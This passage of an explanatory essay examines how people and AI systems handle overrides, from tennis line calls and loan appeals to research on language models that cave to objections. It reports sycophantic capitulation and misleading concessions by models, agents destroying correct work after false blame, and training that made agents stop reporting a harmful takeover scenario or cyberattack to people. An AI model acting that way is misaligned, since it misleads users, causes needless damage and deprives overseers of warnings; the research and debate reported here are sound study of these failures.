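When appeals are limited, people can leave important errors unchallenged. *Challenge or Pass?* (2026) describes a batter who accepted a called third strike that ended the inning with two runners on base, although public tracking data put the pitch outside the strike zone. In another game, a batter successfully challenged the first pitch he faced, with nobody on base. Limiting appeals saves reviewers' time, but people then appeal the cases they feel sure about, which may not be those where an error does the most damage.

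### Human review before or after a loan decision

Organisations can have a person review an algorithm's decisions before they take effect or only on appeal. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, a 2023 conference poster, Xia, Tomaino and colleagues favour review on appeal, arguing that it is cheaper, preserves more of the algorithm's accuracy and gives applicants a second chance. In two preregistered studies, they tested which arrangement people would choose if they were applying for a loan.

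In the first study, 295 online participants imagined a bank where either a person or an algorithm made the initial decision. They chose between a review before they heard the result and a review on appeal. Participants preferred the earlier review when an algorithm decided, which the researchers attribute to algorithm aversion. In the second study, 974 participants rated their preference on a seven-point scale, some after reading a warning that an early review could also turn a favourable decision into an unfavourable one. The researchers conclude that this warning can move people towards review on appeal, but its effect depended on whether a person or an algorithm made the initial decision. This interaction was statistically clear but small, accounting for about 2% of the variation in the ratings.

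The warning is sound advice for an applicant. Suppose an algorithm would approve 60 of 100 loan applicants, and a reviewer reverses one in ten approvals and one in ten refusals. If the reviewer sees every case first, 6 approvals and 4 refusals are reversed, so 58 applicants get loans. If the reviewer sees only appeals, and everyone who is refused appeals, 4 refusals are reversed and every approval stands, so 64 get loans.

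Lenders cannot rely on appeals to correct mistaken approvals, because nobody appeals against being given a loan. Every successful appeal turns a refusal into an approval, which is the riskier kind of change when a default costs the lender more than a wrongful refusal. Xia and colleagues measured applicants' preferences, not the quality of the decisions, so their studies do not show which arrangement a lender should choose.

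Content moderation avoids part of this problem because somebody has a reason to complain whether a post is removed or left up. When Facebook left up posts that people had reported, those people made 1.9 million complaints, about 10% of which succeeded. A loan application has no equivalent of the person who reports a post.

### When a machine can overrule the umpire

The possibility of reversal can also change the initial decision. The most detailed evidence comes from tennis, although there a machine overrules people.

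From March 2006, players at many professional tennis tournaments could challenge an official's call that a ball was in or out. Hawk-Eye then showed the answer to the whole stadium, using several cameras to reconstruct the ball's path with an average error of 3.6 mm. *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 698 men's singles matches, 589 from tournaments with this review and 109 from tournaments without it. Hawk-Eye had recorded where balls landed in all of them, including balls that nobody challenged, so the researchers could count every mistake, which the selective labels problem prevents in bail or lending. They worked out the officials' original calls by combining these records with match results and lists of challenges, and checked their method against video.

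Officials became more willing to call close balls in. Among balls that landed up to 20 mm outside the line, the share they wrongly called in rose by 8.6 percentage points, from about 25%. Among balls up to 20 mm inside it, the share they wrongly called out fell by 4.1 points. Neither change is statistically significant on its own, but the overall shift from wrong "out" calls to wrong "in" calls is. When the researchers compared only tournaments that appear both with and without review, the shift was about 30% smaller and no longer significant, so the evidence is good but not conclusive.

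The likely reason is that a mistaken "out" call is more awkward to correct than a mistaken "in" call. If an official calls a ball in and Hawk-Eye shows it was out, the point is usually over and the winner is clear. A mistaken "out" call stops play, so the umpire has to decide whether to award the point or replay it, in front of the crowd and a player who may disagree.

An official who cares only about accuracy should call a ball in whenever it is more likely in than out. If an overturned "out" call feels twice as bad as an overturned "in" call, the best threshold for calling a ball in drops from 50% to 33%. Balls with a 33% to 50% chance of being in are then called in, although most of them are out. McLaughlin and Spiess's judge, who fears overruling a recommendation to jail someone, shifts their threshold for a similar reason.

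Behaviour within matches fits this explanation. After Hawk-Eye had overturned one of their calls, officials tended to avoid repeating that kind of mistake, especially after a mistaken "out". Almog and colleagues cannot separate embarrassment from other causes, such as officials learning from the corrections. A leading official from the period told them that nobody had instructed umpires to call more balls in.

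Officials apparently did not become careless because Hawk-Eye would catch their mistakes. Within 100 mm of the line, their error rate fell by 1.1 percentage points, or about 8%. Kellogg Insight's *AI Has Entered the Court. Is This Changing Umpires' Calls?* (2024) presented that 8% as an improvement in accuracy, but in the 2026 version of the study it is not statistically significant. The change also differed by type of shot. On balls hit during a rally, mistakes fell by 17%, though this too could be chance. On serves within 20 mm of the line, they rose by 22.9%. Officials probably watch serves closely anyway, so extra attention could add little there, while the new reluctance to call a ball out still affected their calls.

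Final decisions improved much more than the officials' own calls. Of every 100 balls near the line, officials got 13.9 wrong without review and 12.5 wrong with review. Challenges then corrected 3.4 of those, leaving 9.0. So nearly three-quarters of the mistakes stood, even though the reviewer was almost perfect and players very rarely ran out of challenges.

Almog and colleagues calculate that 10.2 mistakes would have remained if officials had not changed their behaviour. The change therefore helped if all mistakes are equally bad, but it made review less valuable if a mistaken "in" call does more than about four times as much harm as a mistaken "out" call.

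### What carries over when people overrule the machine

An AI system that approves loans has no reputation to protect in front of a crowd, so it has no direct counterpart to the officials' embarrassment. Its behaviour can still shift if somebody uses reversals to train or adjust it. If a lender retrained its system on successful appeals, the training data would contain only mistaken refusals, because nobody appeals against a mistaken approval. The system would learn to approve more people whether or not it had been too strict.

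Platforms already use appeals in a similar way. Meta monitors how often users appeal against each automated tool's decisions and how often they win, and its engineers may investigate unusual figures. This monitoring would miss a faulty tool if the people it affected rarely appealed, as in Michigan. Meta also audits random samples of decisions, which can reveal errors even when no one appeals.

The tennis results apply more directly to people who make the first decision with an AI's help. A loan officer who knows that only refusals can be appealed has a reason to approve doubtful borrowers. Bail judges could face the opposite incentive. Almog suggests in Kellogg Insight that they might release fewer people if an algorithm could overturn their releases.

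Two features of tennis limit the comparison. Hawk-Eye is almost never wrong, and Almog and colleagues expect their results to hold mainly where the reviewer is that accurate. People who hear appeals make mistakes, so a first decider can reasonably attribute some reversals to the reviewer's error. Tennis also leaves little room for private information because the only question is where the ball landed, so the study cannot show whether reversals bring in facts that the first decider lacked.

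### Wimbledon without a way back

In 2025, Wimbledon replaced its 300 line judges with Hawk-Eye, so the machine made the first call. The management researcher Feng Li describes one of its failures in a commentary for City St George's, University of London (Armstrong, 2025). During a fourth-round match between Anastasia Pavlyuchenkova and Sonay Kartal, the system did not register that a ball had landed out. Pavlyuchenkova had clearly won the point but had to replay it, and she told the umpire, "they stole the game from me".

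Li writes that the tournament did not seem to offer a formal challenge system or a human override during matches. About 80 former line judges were still on court as assistants, but they could not rule on calls. The evidence needed to correct the error was available, but nobody had the authority to use it.

Li does not think that adding people back would by itself solve the problem, because mixed arrangements often blur who is responsible. A narrow right of reversal would avoid much of that difficulty. On an ordinary close call, an umpire's eyesight is weaker evidence than Hawk-Eye's measurement, and the odds rule favours the machine. When Hawk-Eye has failed to register the ball at all, there is no measurement to use, so a fallible call from the umpire is better than none.

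## How language models respond when a person overrules them

When a person overrules a language model, the model can carry out the person's decision, change its own assessment, or do both. Suppose a model recommends refusing a loan because the applicant's sales have fallen for six months, and the officer approves the loan anyway. The model can prepare the contract and still record the fall in sales and its estimate of a 30% chance of default. The officer's decision takes effect, and an auditor can later find the evidence. That information is lost only if the model omits or hides it, for instance by writing that the loan now looks sound.

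The model should sometimes change its assessment. The officer may know of a new contract that will restore sales, and even an unexplained "I disagree" is evidence if it comes from somebody who is often right. By the odds rule, a model that is 85% sure of an answer should keep that answer but lower its confidence to about 71% when a person who is right 70% of the time independently reaches the opposite one. When the model reports its evidence to that person, however, the useful figure is still 85%. The 71% already includes the person's opinion, so a person who combined the two would count that opinion twice.

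### Objecting without a reason

Research on this question grew out of work on sycophancy, or agreeing with users at the expense of accuracy. *Your Wish Is My Commit* (2026) summarises work by Sharma and colleagues, who showed that assistants trained on human feedback often gave up correct answers when a user objected, and that the preference data used in such training can reward this.

In the standard test, a model answers a question, the user rejects the answer without giving new evidence, and the model answers again. A typical objection is "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Researchers need to score right and wrong first answers separately, because the same objection can make a model abandon a right answer or correct a wrong one.

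Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, gives a formula for the net effect. Let *a* be the share of questions the model gets right at first, *k* the share of those right answers that it abandons, and *c* the share of its wrong answers that it corrects. The objection changes accuracy by

(1 − *a*)*c* − *ak*,

which is positive only when *a* is below *c* / (*c* + *k*).

Suppose a person objects to every answer a model gives, and the model then abandons 10% of its right answers and corrects 40% of its wrong ones. If it first gets 70 of 100 questions right, it loses 7 right answers and gains 12, so it ends with 75. If it first gets 90 right on an easier set, it loses 9 and gains 4, so it ends with 85. At these rates, the objections lower accuracy whenever the model starts above 80%, even though it corrects wrong answers at four times the rate it abandons right ones.

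People usually dispute only some answers, though. If half of the answers they dispute are wrong, 100 objections to this model produce 20 corrections and 5 new errors. As with appeals, the result depends on how well people choose what to dispute, which the standard test doesn't measure.

Small models do badly on the test. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) reports that two of them abandoned 42–43% of their right answers and corrected only 12.5–14% of their wrong ones. In *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale* (2026), the smallest models abandoned right answers at three to five times the rate at which they corrected wrong ones. The two rates were about equal in models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and the ratio fell to 0.7 in a model with 14 billion. The paper concludes that objections stop doing net harm at that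 size, but even at equal rates, a model that is right more than half the time would lose accuracy, because it has more right answers to abandon than wrong ones to correct. At a ratio of 0.7, a model would lose accuracy if it were right more than about 59% of the time.

The effect of an objection also depends on how much the model can write before answering again. Lee gave Qwen3-4B, a small open model, 1,000 multiple-choice questions and objected to every answer without giving a reason. When the model could write at most 96 tokens (words or parts of words) before answering again, it corrected 12.3% of its wrong answers, and accuracy fell by 1.3 percentage points, which could be chance. With up to 1,024 tokens, it corrected 43.2%, and accuracy rose by 5.7 points, although it also abandoned slightly more right answers. Even an objection without a reason can therefore help by prompting the model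 to check its work, provided it has room to do so.

Training or adjusting models simply to stand firm is risky. Lee altered Qwen3-4B's internal activity so that it never abandoned a right answer in a test that allowed no written reasoning. The model's correction rate fell from 13.8% to 1.5%, and its accuracy did not improve. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) warns that methods for reducing sycophancy can also make models less responsive to real evidence.

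A model can also concede to the user and then keep its original answer. Another of Lee's models, OLMo-2 7B, opened 80% of its replies with a concession such as "You're right", but abandoned only about 20% of its right answers. A user who read only the opening would usually be wrong about whether the model had changed its answer.

### Stubborn and easily swayed

The same model can give too much weight to its first answer and also overreact to criticism. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) separated these two tendencies in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* by controlling whether a model could see its first answer.

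Researchers asked Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, to choose between two possible latitudes for a city. They then told it that another language model, with a stated accuracy of between 50% and 100%, had agreed or disagreed with its answer, or they withheld the other model's answer. The other model did not exist, so the researchers could vary its advice. They showed Gemma its own first answer in half of the trials and replaced it with "xx" in the rest. They measured Gemma's confidence from the probabilities it assigned to the two options.

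| | First answer visible | First answer hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Changed its answer, all trials | 13.1% | 32.5% |
| Changed its answer after opposing advice | 39.2% | 85.0% |
| Final confidence in the first answer after opposing advice, compared with Bayes' rule | 0.09 too high | 0.30 too low |

Showing Gemma its own answer raised its confidence by about 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, although the answer contained no new information. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports a similar effect in six newer open models, which were up to 26% more confident in their own answers than in identical answers that appeared to come from a user.

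When Gemma could not see its first answer, opposing advice changed its confidence about 2.6 times as much as Bayes' rule implies, but supporting advice only 1.1 times as much. If a model is 80% confident and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees, its confidence should fall to 63%, so it should keep its answer. A fall 2.6 times as large would take it to about 36%, and it would switch. Even when the adviser's stated accuracy was 50%, no better than a coin toss between two options, Gemma switched more often than not unless its initial confidence was above 77%.

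In an ordinary conversation, the model's first answer stays visible to it, so the two biases partly cancel. This is only mildly reassuring, because neither bias depends on who has the better evidence. Long tasks may carry more risk, because software often summarizes the earlier conversation to save space. If the summary leaves out the model's conclusion, the model might abandon it much more easily when a person disagrees.

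This experiment presented its advice as coming from an AI, and a model might respond differently to a person's objection. Kumaran and colleagues found the same two biases in GPT-4o, but all the models they tested are now old.

Asking a model how sure it is may not help a person decide whether to insist on overruling it. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, finds that the confidence a model states mainly reflects how ready it is to commit to an answer. The probabilities the model assigns to possible answers are a better guide to whether it is right, but most users never see them.

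### Similar scores, different behaviour

Huang and Zhang (2026) tested eleven models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*. They replayed each conversation with and without the user's objection to subtract the answer changes that would have happened anyway.

When a user stated the opposite answer to an arithmetic problem with some confidence, Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its wrong answers more often than its right ones, by 51 percentage points. It visibly recalculated in 15% of replies when the user did not object, but in 70–91% under four of the six politely worded objections, and 85–94% of those recalculations reached the correct answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its right answers more often than its wrong ones, by 16.5 points. When its reply to the objection showed no calculation, it switched 98% of the time. Simply counting changed answers would make both models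 look sycophantic, even though the objections improved Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers and worsened Claude Haiku 4.5's.

The form of the objection also affected how often models changed their answers. On moral questions with no agreed answer, GPT-5 mini changed its verdict 38 percentage points more often when the user stated the opposite opinion, but only 5 points more often when the user mildly disputed the answer without stating one. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the increases were 13 points with a stated opinion and 22 points with a mild dispute. Neither objection had an effect on Claude Opus 5. A developer who tests a model with only one kind of objection therefore learns little about how it will respond to the other.

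The effects were roughly 40 points larger on questions where a model's answers already varied between attempts. Some of that difference is reasonable, since weak evidence should affect a model's answer more when that answer is uncertain.

### Agents blamed for work that was correct

When an agent wrongly gives in to a person's objection, it can act on the mistake and do damage that a wrong answer alone would not. Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, tested how agents respond to false blame in 365 tasks. In each task, the agent either inherited correct work with saved evidence or did the work itself and verified it. A later message falsely blamed that work for a problem. The agent could not access the facts needed to settle the matter, so the right response was to leave the work alone and ask for the missing evidence.

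In one task, an infrastructure lead blamed a website's security certificate setting for an error. No replacement certificate existed, and removing the setting would take the secure site offline. GPT-5.6 Sol noted both facts and deleted the setting anyway. Three other models kept it and asked the certificate provider to check.

Across 14 models running in Claude Code, a program that lets a model edit files and run commands, the share of runs in which the agent damaged correct work ranged from 12.5% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 60% for MiniMax-M2.7. Stronger models damaged work less often, but when they did, they had often already cited evidence that it was correct. Claude Opus 5 damaged work in about 20% of its runs, and in about 59% of those it had first cited such evidence. Qwen-3.5-9B, a small model, accepted blame before doing the damage in 95% of its damaging runs.

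The messages did not say what to change, so these agents chose the damaging remedy themselves. They could have kept the work and asked for evidence without disobeying anyone.

Mao and colleagues then told two of the models to require new, checkable evidence before undoing verified work. Damaging runs fell from 42% to 13%. But every accusation in the benchmark was false, so an agent that ignored all criticism would get a perfect score. Like the question-answering tests, the benchmark needs cases in which the critic is right, which Mao and colleagues say their design can include.

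More rounds of review may not protect an agent from sycophancy either. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that feedback loops and built-in prompts to reconsider increased harmful sycophancy compared with a single exchange. Lee's results seem to conflict with this, but Lee gave models more room to reason after one objection rather than asking them to reconsider repeatedly.

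A mistaken correction can also cause errors in later tasks. In *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026), agents failed 43.4% of later tasks in a different subject area when they had saved a user's false claim to memory, compared with 17.8% when the claim stayed in the original conversation. This is a reason for a lender to record an override as one officer's decision about one borrower rather than as a fact about borrowers in general.

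Some corrections change the user's goal rather than dispute a fact. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) introduces a benchmark for web agents whose users interrupt a long task to correct an error or revise the goal. If a user now wants a later flight, the agent should adopt the new goal without asking for evidence, because the user is the authority on what they want. But if the user says that the later flight is cheaper, the agent should check, because the user could be wrong.

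### What developers ask of their models

The two best-known sets of published rules treat obedience and agreement as separate matters. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (January 2026) describes the values and behaviour the company wants its Claude models to have. Anthropic asks Claude not to undermine "appropriately sanctioned humans acting as a check on AI systems", for example when they tell it to stop an action, even if Claude is confident in its own reasoning. But Anthropic says this does not mean blind obedience, or doing whatever an individual user says. Claude may express strong disagreement through legitimate channels and decline to take an active part in projects it finds morally abhorrent.

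Claude can accept being stopped without saying that the decision to stop it was right. Anthropic also asks Claude to be honest, so Claude should not agree that a correct answer is wrong just because a user rejects it.

OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains the company's equivalent document. Its core is a "Chain of Command" that determines what a model should do when instructions from OpenAI, developers and users conflict. Under the Model Spec, agents should also fill in details that an instruction leaves open, while carefully controlling side effects in the real world. This applies directly to an agent that receives a complaint that doesn't specify a remedy.

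Such a ranking of instructions governs a model's actions but not its beliefs. The Model Spec covers disagreement separately. Its February 2025 version allows a model to push back politely when a request conflicts with its principles or the user's interests, and The Decoder quotes OpenAI as wanting models to behave like "a firm sounding board".

These documents describe intentions. Anthropic concedes that training is difficult and that Claude may not always behave as the constitution describes.

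### Accepting a mistaken override

In the off-switch game, a robot has a reason to defer only while it is uncertain. Anthropic asks its models to accept correction even when they are confident, because flawed training could give a model mistaken beliefs or harmful values and complete confidence in them. A model that accepted correction only when it was unsure would resist when it was confident and wrong, which is when people would most need to stop it.

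Suppose people stop a confident model 100 times. In 95 cases the model was right, and each stop loses 1 unit. In the other 5 it was wrong because of a flaw in its training, and going ahead would have lost 100 units each time. A model that always accepts the stop loses 95 units, while one that always goes ahead loses 500. The model cannot do better by choosing which stops to accept, because it is equally confident in all 100 cases. With these losses, accepting is the better policy if more than about 1% of the stops are justified.

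The argument depends on the possible harm being large. If going ahead lost only 10 units in each of the 5 bad cases, always going ahead would lose 50 units, while always accepting the override would still lose 95. The argument is stronger for an order to stop than for an order to act, since people can usually restart a paused task but may be unable to restore a deleted database. Anthropic limits its request to the current period of AI development, when people have few other safeguards against such flaws.

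This policy can waste good information. In the example, people overrule the language model 95 times when it is right, and the two-sided information model showed that always waiting for a person can leave an AI system's knowledge unused. The language model may reduce this loss by accepting the stop and explaining why it disagrees. If the explanation leads people to withdraw 60 of the 95 mistaken stops, the loss falls from 95 units to 35.

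But the explanation has to help people tell good stops from bad ones. If it also led them to abandon just one of the 5 justified stops, the loss would rise to 135 units, which is worse than if the model had given no explanation. The hiring experiment described earlier suggests this can happen, because seeing the AI's reasoning reduced what people gained from their own information. A model should therefore present the evidence for and against its recommendation, and how reliable that evidence is, instead of arguing for the recommendation.

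People also have to notice the model's disagreement. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) finds that when language models correct a user's false claim, they often mix the correction with agreement, which can obscure it. They also push back less against a claim attributed to a textbook than against one attributed to a friend. If a model mixed disagreement with agreement after an override, the person could miss the evidence it disclosed.

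### Whether training preserves reporting

The reply also depends on models continuing to tell people about problems, and training can make them less likely to do so. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a 120-billion-parameter model to work in teams of up to nine agents, all of which received the same reward based on the team's results. They tested the model at ten points during training, running each of three simulated scenarios 30 times at each point.

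| Scenario | Harmful act | Reported to people at step 50 | Lowest level | At step 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents could take control from a human committee | No agent did it | Every run | 7% of runs or fewer | 7% of runs or fewer |
| Engineers are asked to sign a doctored safety report | At least 99% refused | 68% of engineers | 36–38% | 53% |
| Other agents press the team to join a cyberattack | No agent joined | 77% of runs | 0% | 0% |

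In two of the three scenarios, the agents largely stopped telling people about the problem, and the decline lasted. A developer who checked only whether the agents refused to do harm would have found almost nothing wrong. In the safety-report scenario, reporting fell, recovered to 68% at step 190, and was lower again at step 200. The net change from step 50 to step 200 was not statistically significant.

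For most of the training, this was not because the agents failed to think of reporting. In the cyberattack scenario, at least one agent's reasoning included the option of alerting the people in charge in 97–100% of runs up to step 180. The share then fell to 70% at step 200.

Zarov and colleagues suggest that reporting declined because training never rewarded it. They cannot confirm this because they did not train a second version with a reward for reporting. The decline also might not occur in models trained in other ways. The scenarios test whether agents volunteer a concern, not whether they repeat one after a person has overruled them, and repeating a concern could be harder.

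They plan to try rewarding agents for reporting concerns to people outside the team. Rewarding every report could backfire, because agents would then report harmless cases too and their warnings would lose their value, as in Tong's warehouse example. The reward would have to depend on whether the concern was justified, so somebody would have to investigate at least a sample of the reports.

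## Tests of different override designs

In most of the experiments so far, a person saw an AI's output and then made the decision. An organisation can also divide the work in other ways, which affects how the person's private information is used. Earlier sections covered two small changes. Making doctors decide before they saw the AI's answer did not protect them from a failing AI, and paying people to think for themselves helped only when the bonus was aimed at cases where the AI was weak. This section covers designs that make larger changes to how the work is divided.

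| Design | What happens to the person's information |
|---|---|
| Selective automation | The person uses it only in cases the AI is unsure about |
| Independent judgements | It counts as one vote, and a second person breaks ties |
| Coarser signals | The person decides, but sees less of the AI's evidence |
| Guided disagreement | The person looks for conflicts in the AI's stated reasons |
| Limited overrides | The person has to save it for the cases that matter most |
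| Human input | An algorithm decides how much weight it deserves |

### Letting the AI decide when it is confident

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025, revised August 2026) ask in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* which cases an AI should decide alone. Their AI estimates the probability that a statement is true. Its estimates are calibrated, meaning that 70% of the statements it rates at 70% are true. If it decides these alone, it calls them all true and is right 70% of the time. The researchers then need to know whether people who see a 70% prediction are right less often than that. If so, the AI should decide alone.

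The researchers can measure people's accuracy at every prediction from 0% to 100% and use the resulting curve to predict how well many designs would work without testing each one. This assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see, not on how the message is worded or how the probability was produced. The shape of the curve also indicates whether to hide any information. If the curve is convex, bending upwards like a bowl, showing people exact predictions of 40% and 60% works at least as well as telling them 50% both times.

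In the first experiment, 1,501 people each judged 30 statements based on Wikipedia. They saw a prediction from OpenAI's GPT-4o and had a link to a Google search. GPT-4o had no internet access, so anything people found online was potentially private information. On average, people were right 73.5% of the time and GPT-4o 73.3%, but which was more accurate depended on GPT-4o's prediction. When the prediction was 50%, people were right 62% of the time. When it was below 33% or above 69%, they would have done better to follow it.

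People also spent about 40% less time on a statement when GPT-4o was certain than when it was at 50%, but they still overrode its answer too often. Spending less time would have made sense if they had accepted the answer. These were the overconfident fact-checkers mentioned earlier, and 29% of the statements they rated as certainly false were true.

The researchers then tested five designs on new participants, who made 80,000 judgements.

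| Design | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| People decide everything, without AI | 67.3% | 68.9% |
| People decide everything and see the exact prediction | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People decide everything and see one of three broad predictions | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| AI decides when confident, and people decide the rest without its prediction | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| AI decides when confident, and people decide the rest with its prediction | 75.1% | 74.9% |

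Selective automation with the prediction shown was 1.6 percentage points more accurate than the AI alone. When people made the final decision on every statement, they were 1.0 point less accurate than the AI alone, even though they saw its prediction. Selective automation also cut the average time people spent per statement from 45 seconds to 20.

Showing people the AI's prediction in the cases they decided added only 0.2 points, which could easily be chance. A low-confidence prediction carries little information, so most of the benefit came from choosing the right cases to hand to people.

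People have less to add when the AI is more accurate. GPT-5.6 Sol with web search gets 86.4% of the statements right on its own. Using the curve from the first experiment, the researchers calculate that the best design would send 13.9% of statements to people, compared with 45.5% for GPT-4o, and would raise accuracy to 86.7%. If people decided everything with Sol's predictions in view, accuracy would fall to 83.0%. These figures assume that people would treat a 90% prediction from Sol as they treated one from GPT-4o. They may also overstate how much people would add, because Sol can do the web searches itself.

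The main weakness of this design is that an AI's confidence is a poor guide to whether a person has relevant information that the AI lacks. The Zhejiang lender's system might have high confidence in a decision to refuse a borrower because of a lawsuit, when only an interview would reveal that the lawsuit is about to end. Automating such cases may raise accuracy on average, but it prevents the corrections that officers would have made. A right of appeal could allow some of those corrections, if the borrowers know what information the system lacked.

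### A second person to break ties

Selective automation depends on the AI to recognise hard cases. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, find them through disagreement between a person and an AI. In their "hybrid confirmation tree", the two judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer is final. If they disagree, a second person decides without having seen the AI's advice.

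Let *a* be the AI's accuracy and *p* the accuracy of each person, and assume that all their errors are independent. Then

accuracy = *pa* + *p*(1 − *a*)*p* + (1 − *p*)*ap*.

If the AI is right 80% of the time and each person 75%, the first person and the AI are both right in 60 cases out of 100. They disagree in 35 cases, which the second person decides. The first person is right in 15 of these, and the second person picks the right answer in about 11 of them. The AI is right in the other 20, and the second person gets 15 of them right. That makes about 86 correct decisions in total, more than the AI or either person would make alone.

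The tree overrules the AI only when two people independently reach the opposite answer. By the odds rule, it is therefore more accurate than the AI alone only if the square of the odds that one person is right exceeds the odds that the AI is right. If each person is right 75% of the time, their individual odds are 3 to 1 and their combined odds are 9 to 1, so the tree improves on any AI that is right less than 90% of the time.

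Berger and colleagues tested the tree on ten existing datasets with more than 41,000 human judgements, on subjects including skin cancer, fake videos and rearrest. They simulated its use rather than running it live. They paired people who had judged the same case without AI, worked out what the tree would have decided, and compared this with the decisions of people who had seen the AI's advice. The tree was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, and by 4.45 points overall.

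Its advantage came from cases in which the AI disagreed with the first person:

| | Person with AI advice | Second person in the tree |
|---|---|---|
| AI right: chose its answer | 34% | 71% |
| AI wrong: rejected its answer | 80% | 47% |

The tree made better use of the AI's evidence but worse use of the first person's. It did better overall because the AI was right 77% of the time. The 47% also shows that cases that misled the AI tended to mislead people too, whereas the formula assumes that errors are independent.

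This is a serious drawback when the first person has private information. A loan officer who learns in an interview that a lawsuit will soon end has only one vote. A colleague who has not met the borrower will probably side with the system, and the information will then be lost. The lender could give the colleague the officer's notes, but then the two judgements would no longer be independent.

The comparison also favours the tree because the tree needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset, while the people with AI advice worked alone. A fairer test would give those people a second opinion too.

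The choice of second person also matters. When the first person was weak at the task, adding a strong tiebreaker produced accuracy 17 percentage points higher than giving the first person AI advice, while adding another weak judge produced accuracy 1 point lower. A hospital could therefore reserve its senior doctors for cases where the first doctor and the AI disagree. But the tree is a poor choice when nobody is good at the task. People spotted fake hotel reviews only 51% of the time, compared with 87% for the AI. With those figures, the formula gives the tree an accuracy of about 69%.

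### Showing people less

Some organisations must leave every final decision to a person, but they can still choose what that person sees. In *Calibrated Coarsening*, Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025) show people whether an AI's score is above or below a threshold instead of showing the exact score.

Giving people less precise AI estimates can improve decisions if they give the AI too little weight. For example, a loan specialist who dislikes an application might refuse it even though the AI estimates a 60% chance of repayment. If the specialist learns only that the estimate is above 50%, and estimates above 50% average 80%, the specialist may approve the loan because 80% is more persuasive than 60%. Similarly, a specialist who would approve an application with an estimate just below 50% may refuse it if told only that the estimate is below 50%.

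Dreyfuss and Hoong tested this on 149 loan specialists in the United States with an average of 12 years' experience. Each judged 50 real applications, ten under each of five conditions, and earned 10 cents per correct decision. The researchers knew which borrowers had repaid on time.

| What specialists saw besides the application | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.8% |
| The exact score | 69.8% |
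| Whether the score was above 30% | 68.8% |
| Whether the score was above 50% | 73.8% |
| Whether the score was above 70% | 66.6% |

The 50% message worked best, and specialists decided about 7% faster with it than with the exact score. The researchers had predicted this threshold because 50% is where the AI alone would switch from refusing to approving if both errors were equally bad.

Even with the best message, the specialists' accuracy was 8 percentage points below the 82% the AI would have achieved alone. They had no private information, because the AI had already used everything in the application, so the message helped by discouraging overrides that had no useful evidence behind them. In the fact-checking experiment, where people could look things up, three broad predictions worked about as well as exact ones. The two experiments also had different participants and tasks, so private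 information may not be the only reason their results differed.

A coarse message can mislead someone who does have private information. Suppose a specialist has independent evidence against a borrower that is right 85% of the time, which gives odds of 5.7 to 1. By the odds rule, the specialist should overrule a score of 60%, with odds of 1.5 to 1, but not a score of 95%, with odds of 19 to 1. If the specialist is told only that the score is above 50%, and such scores average 80%, the odds are 4 to 1 and the specialist will refuse both borrowers.

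Braghieri (2026) proves in *Paternalistic Information Design* that redesigning information does least to correct people's biases in the decisions where that information would be most valuable to someone who weighed it properly.

A lender could also fit the threshold to each specialist. Dreyfuss and Hoong estimate that this would change the threshold for about 45% of specialists and raise accuracy by 2.5 points. Specialists may also accept a simpler signal. Given a choice, 80 of the 149 preferred a yes-or-no message or no AI at all to the exact score.

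### Overriding when the AI's reasons conflict

Another way to reduce bad overrides is to give people more information. In the lending experiment from *The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025), which Tian Lu described in the first section, evaluators made better overrides when they could see the main factors behind a recommendation.

In the Arizona State University interview, Lu says the useful overrides came mainly when evaluators noticed that the algorithm's output seemed contradictory. For example, it might recommend refusing a loan while listing a steady income and a clean repayment record among the main factors. An evaluator can notice this without having any information about the borrower beyond what the algorithm used.

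A contradiction is a useful warning if it is more common when the algorithm is wrong. Suppose an algorithm is wrong in 10 of 100 cases, and its reasons conflict in 6 of those 10 and in 4 of the other 90. An evaluator who overrides all 10 recommendations with conflicting reasons corrects 6 errors and creates 4, so accuracy rises from 90% to 92%.

An evaluator who overrides the AI only when its reasoning is inconsistent can't catch an error that comes from a missing fact. If the Zhejiang system refuses a borrower because of a lawsuit, for example, its reasoning is consistent, so the evaluator will let the refusal stand. Evaluators therefore need a separate way to bring private information into the decision.

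The approach also requires explanations that report what the algorithm used, including factors that count against its recommendation. In the hiring experiment described earlier, a language model wrote only arguments that supported the recommendation. Such explanations hide the contradictions that would otherwise warn people, and may make them more willing to follow a bad recommendation.

Lu also recommends that lenders set rules for when staff may override an algorithm, and regularly check how overrides affect mistaken approvals and mistaken refusals. A lender that did this could learn whether contradictions predict errors in its own system.

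### A limited number of overrides

A manager who thinks staff override too often could limit the number of overrides. *Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026) models how someone should use a fixed number of overrides over a fixed number of periods. In each period, two households need help and one housing place is available. A standing rule gives the place to the more vulnerable household, but a caseworker can override the rule when the other household would benefit more.

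The best policy is to use an override only if the gain is at least as large as the expected value of saving it. Suppose there are two periods and one override. In the second period, the caseworker has no reason to save the override and will use it for any gain. The expected value of saving it in the first period is therefore the average gain available in the second.

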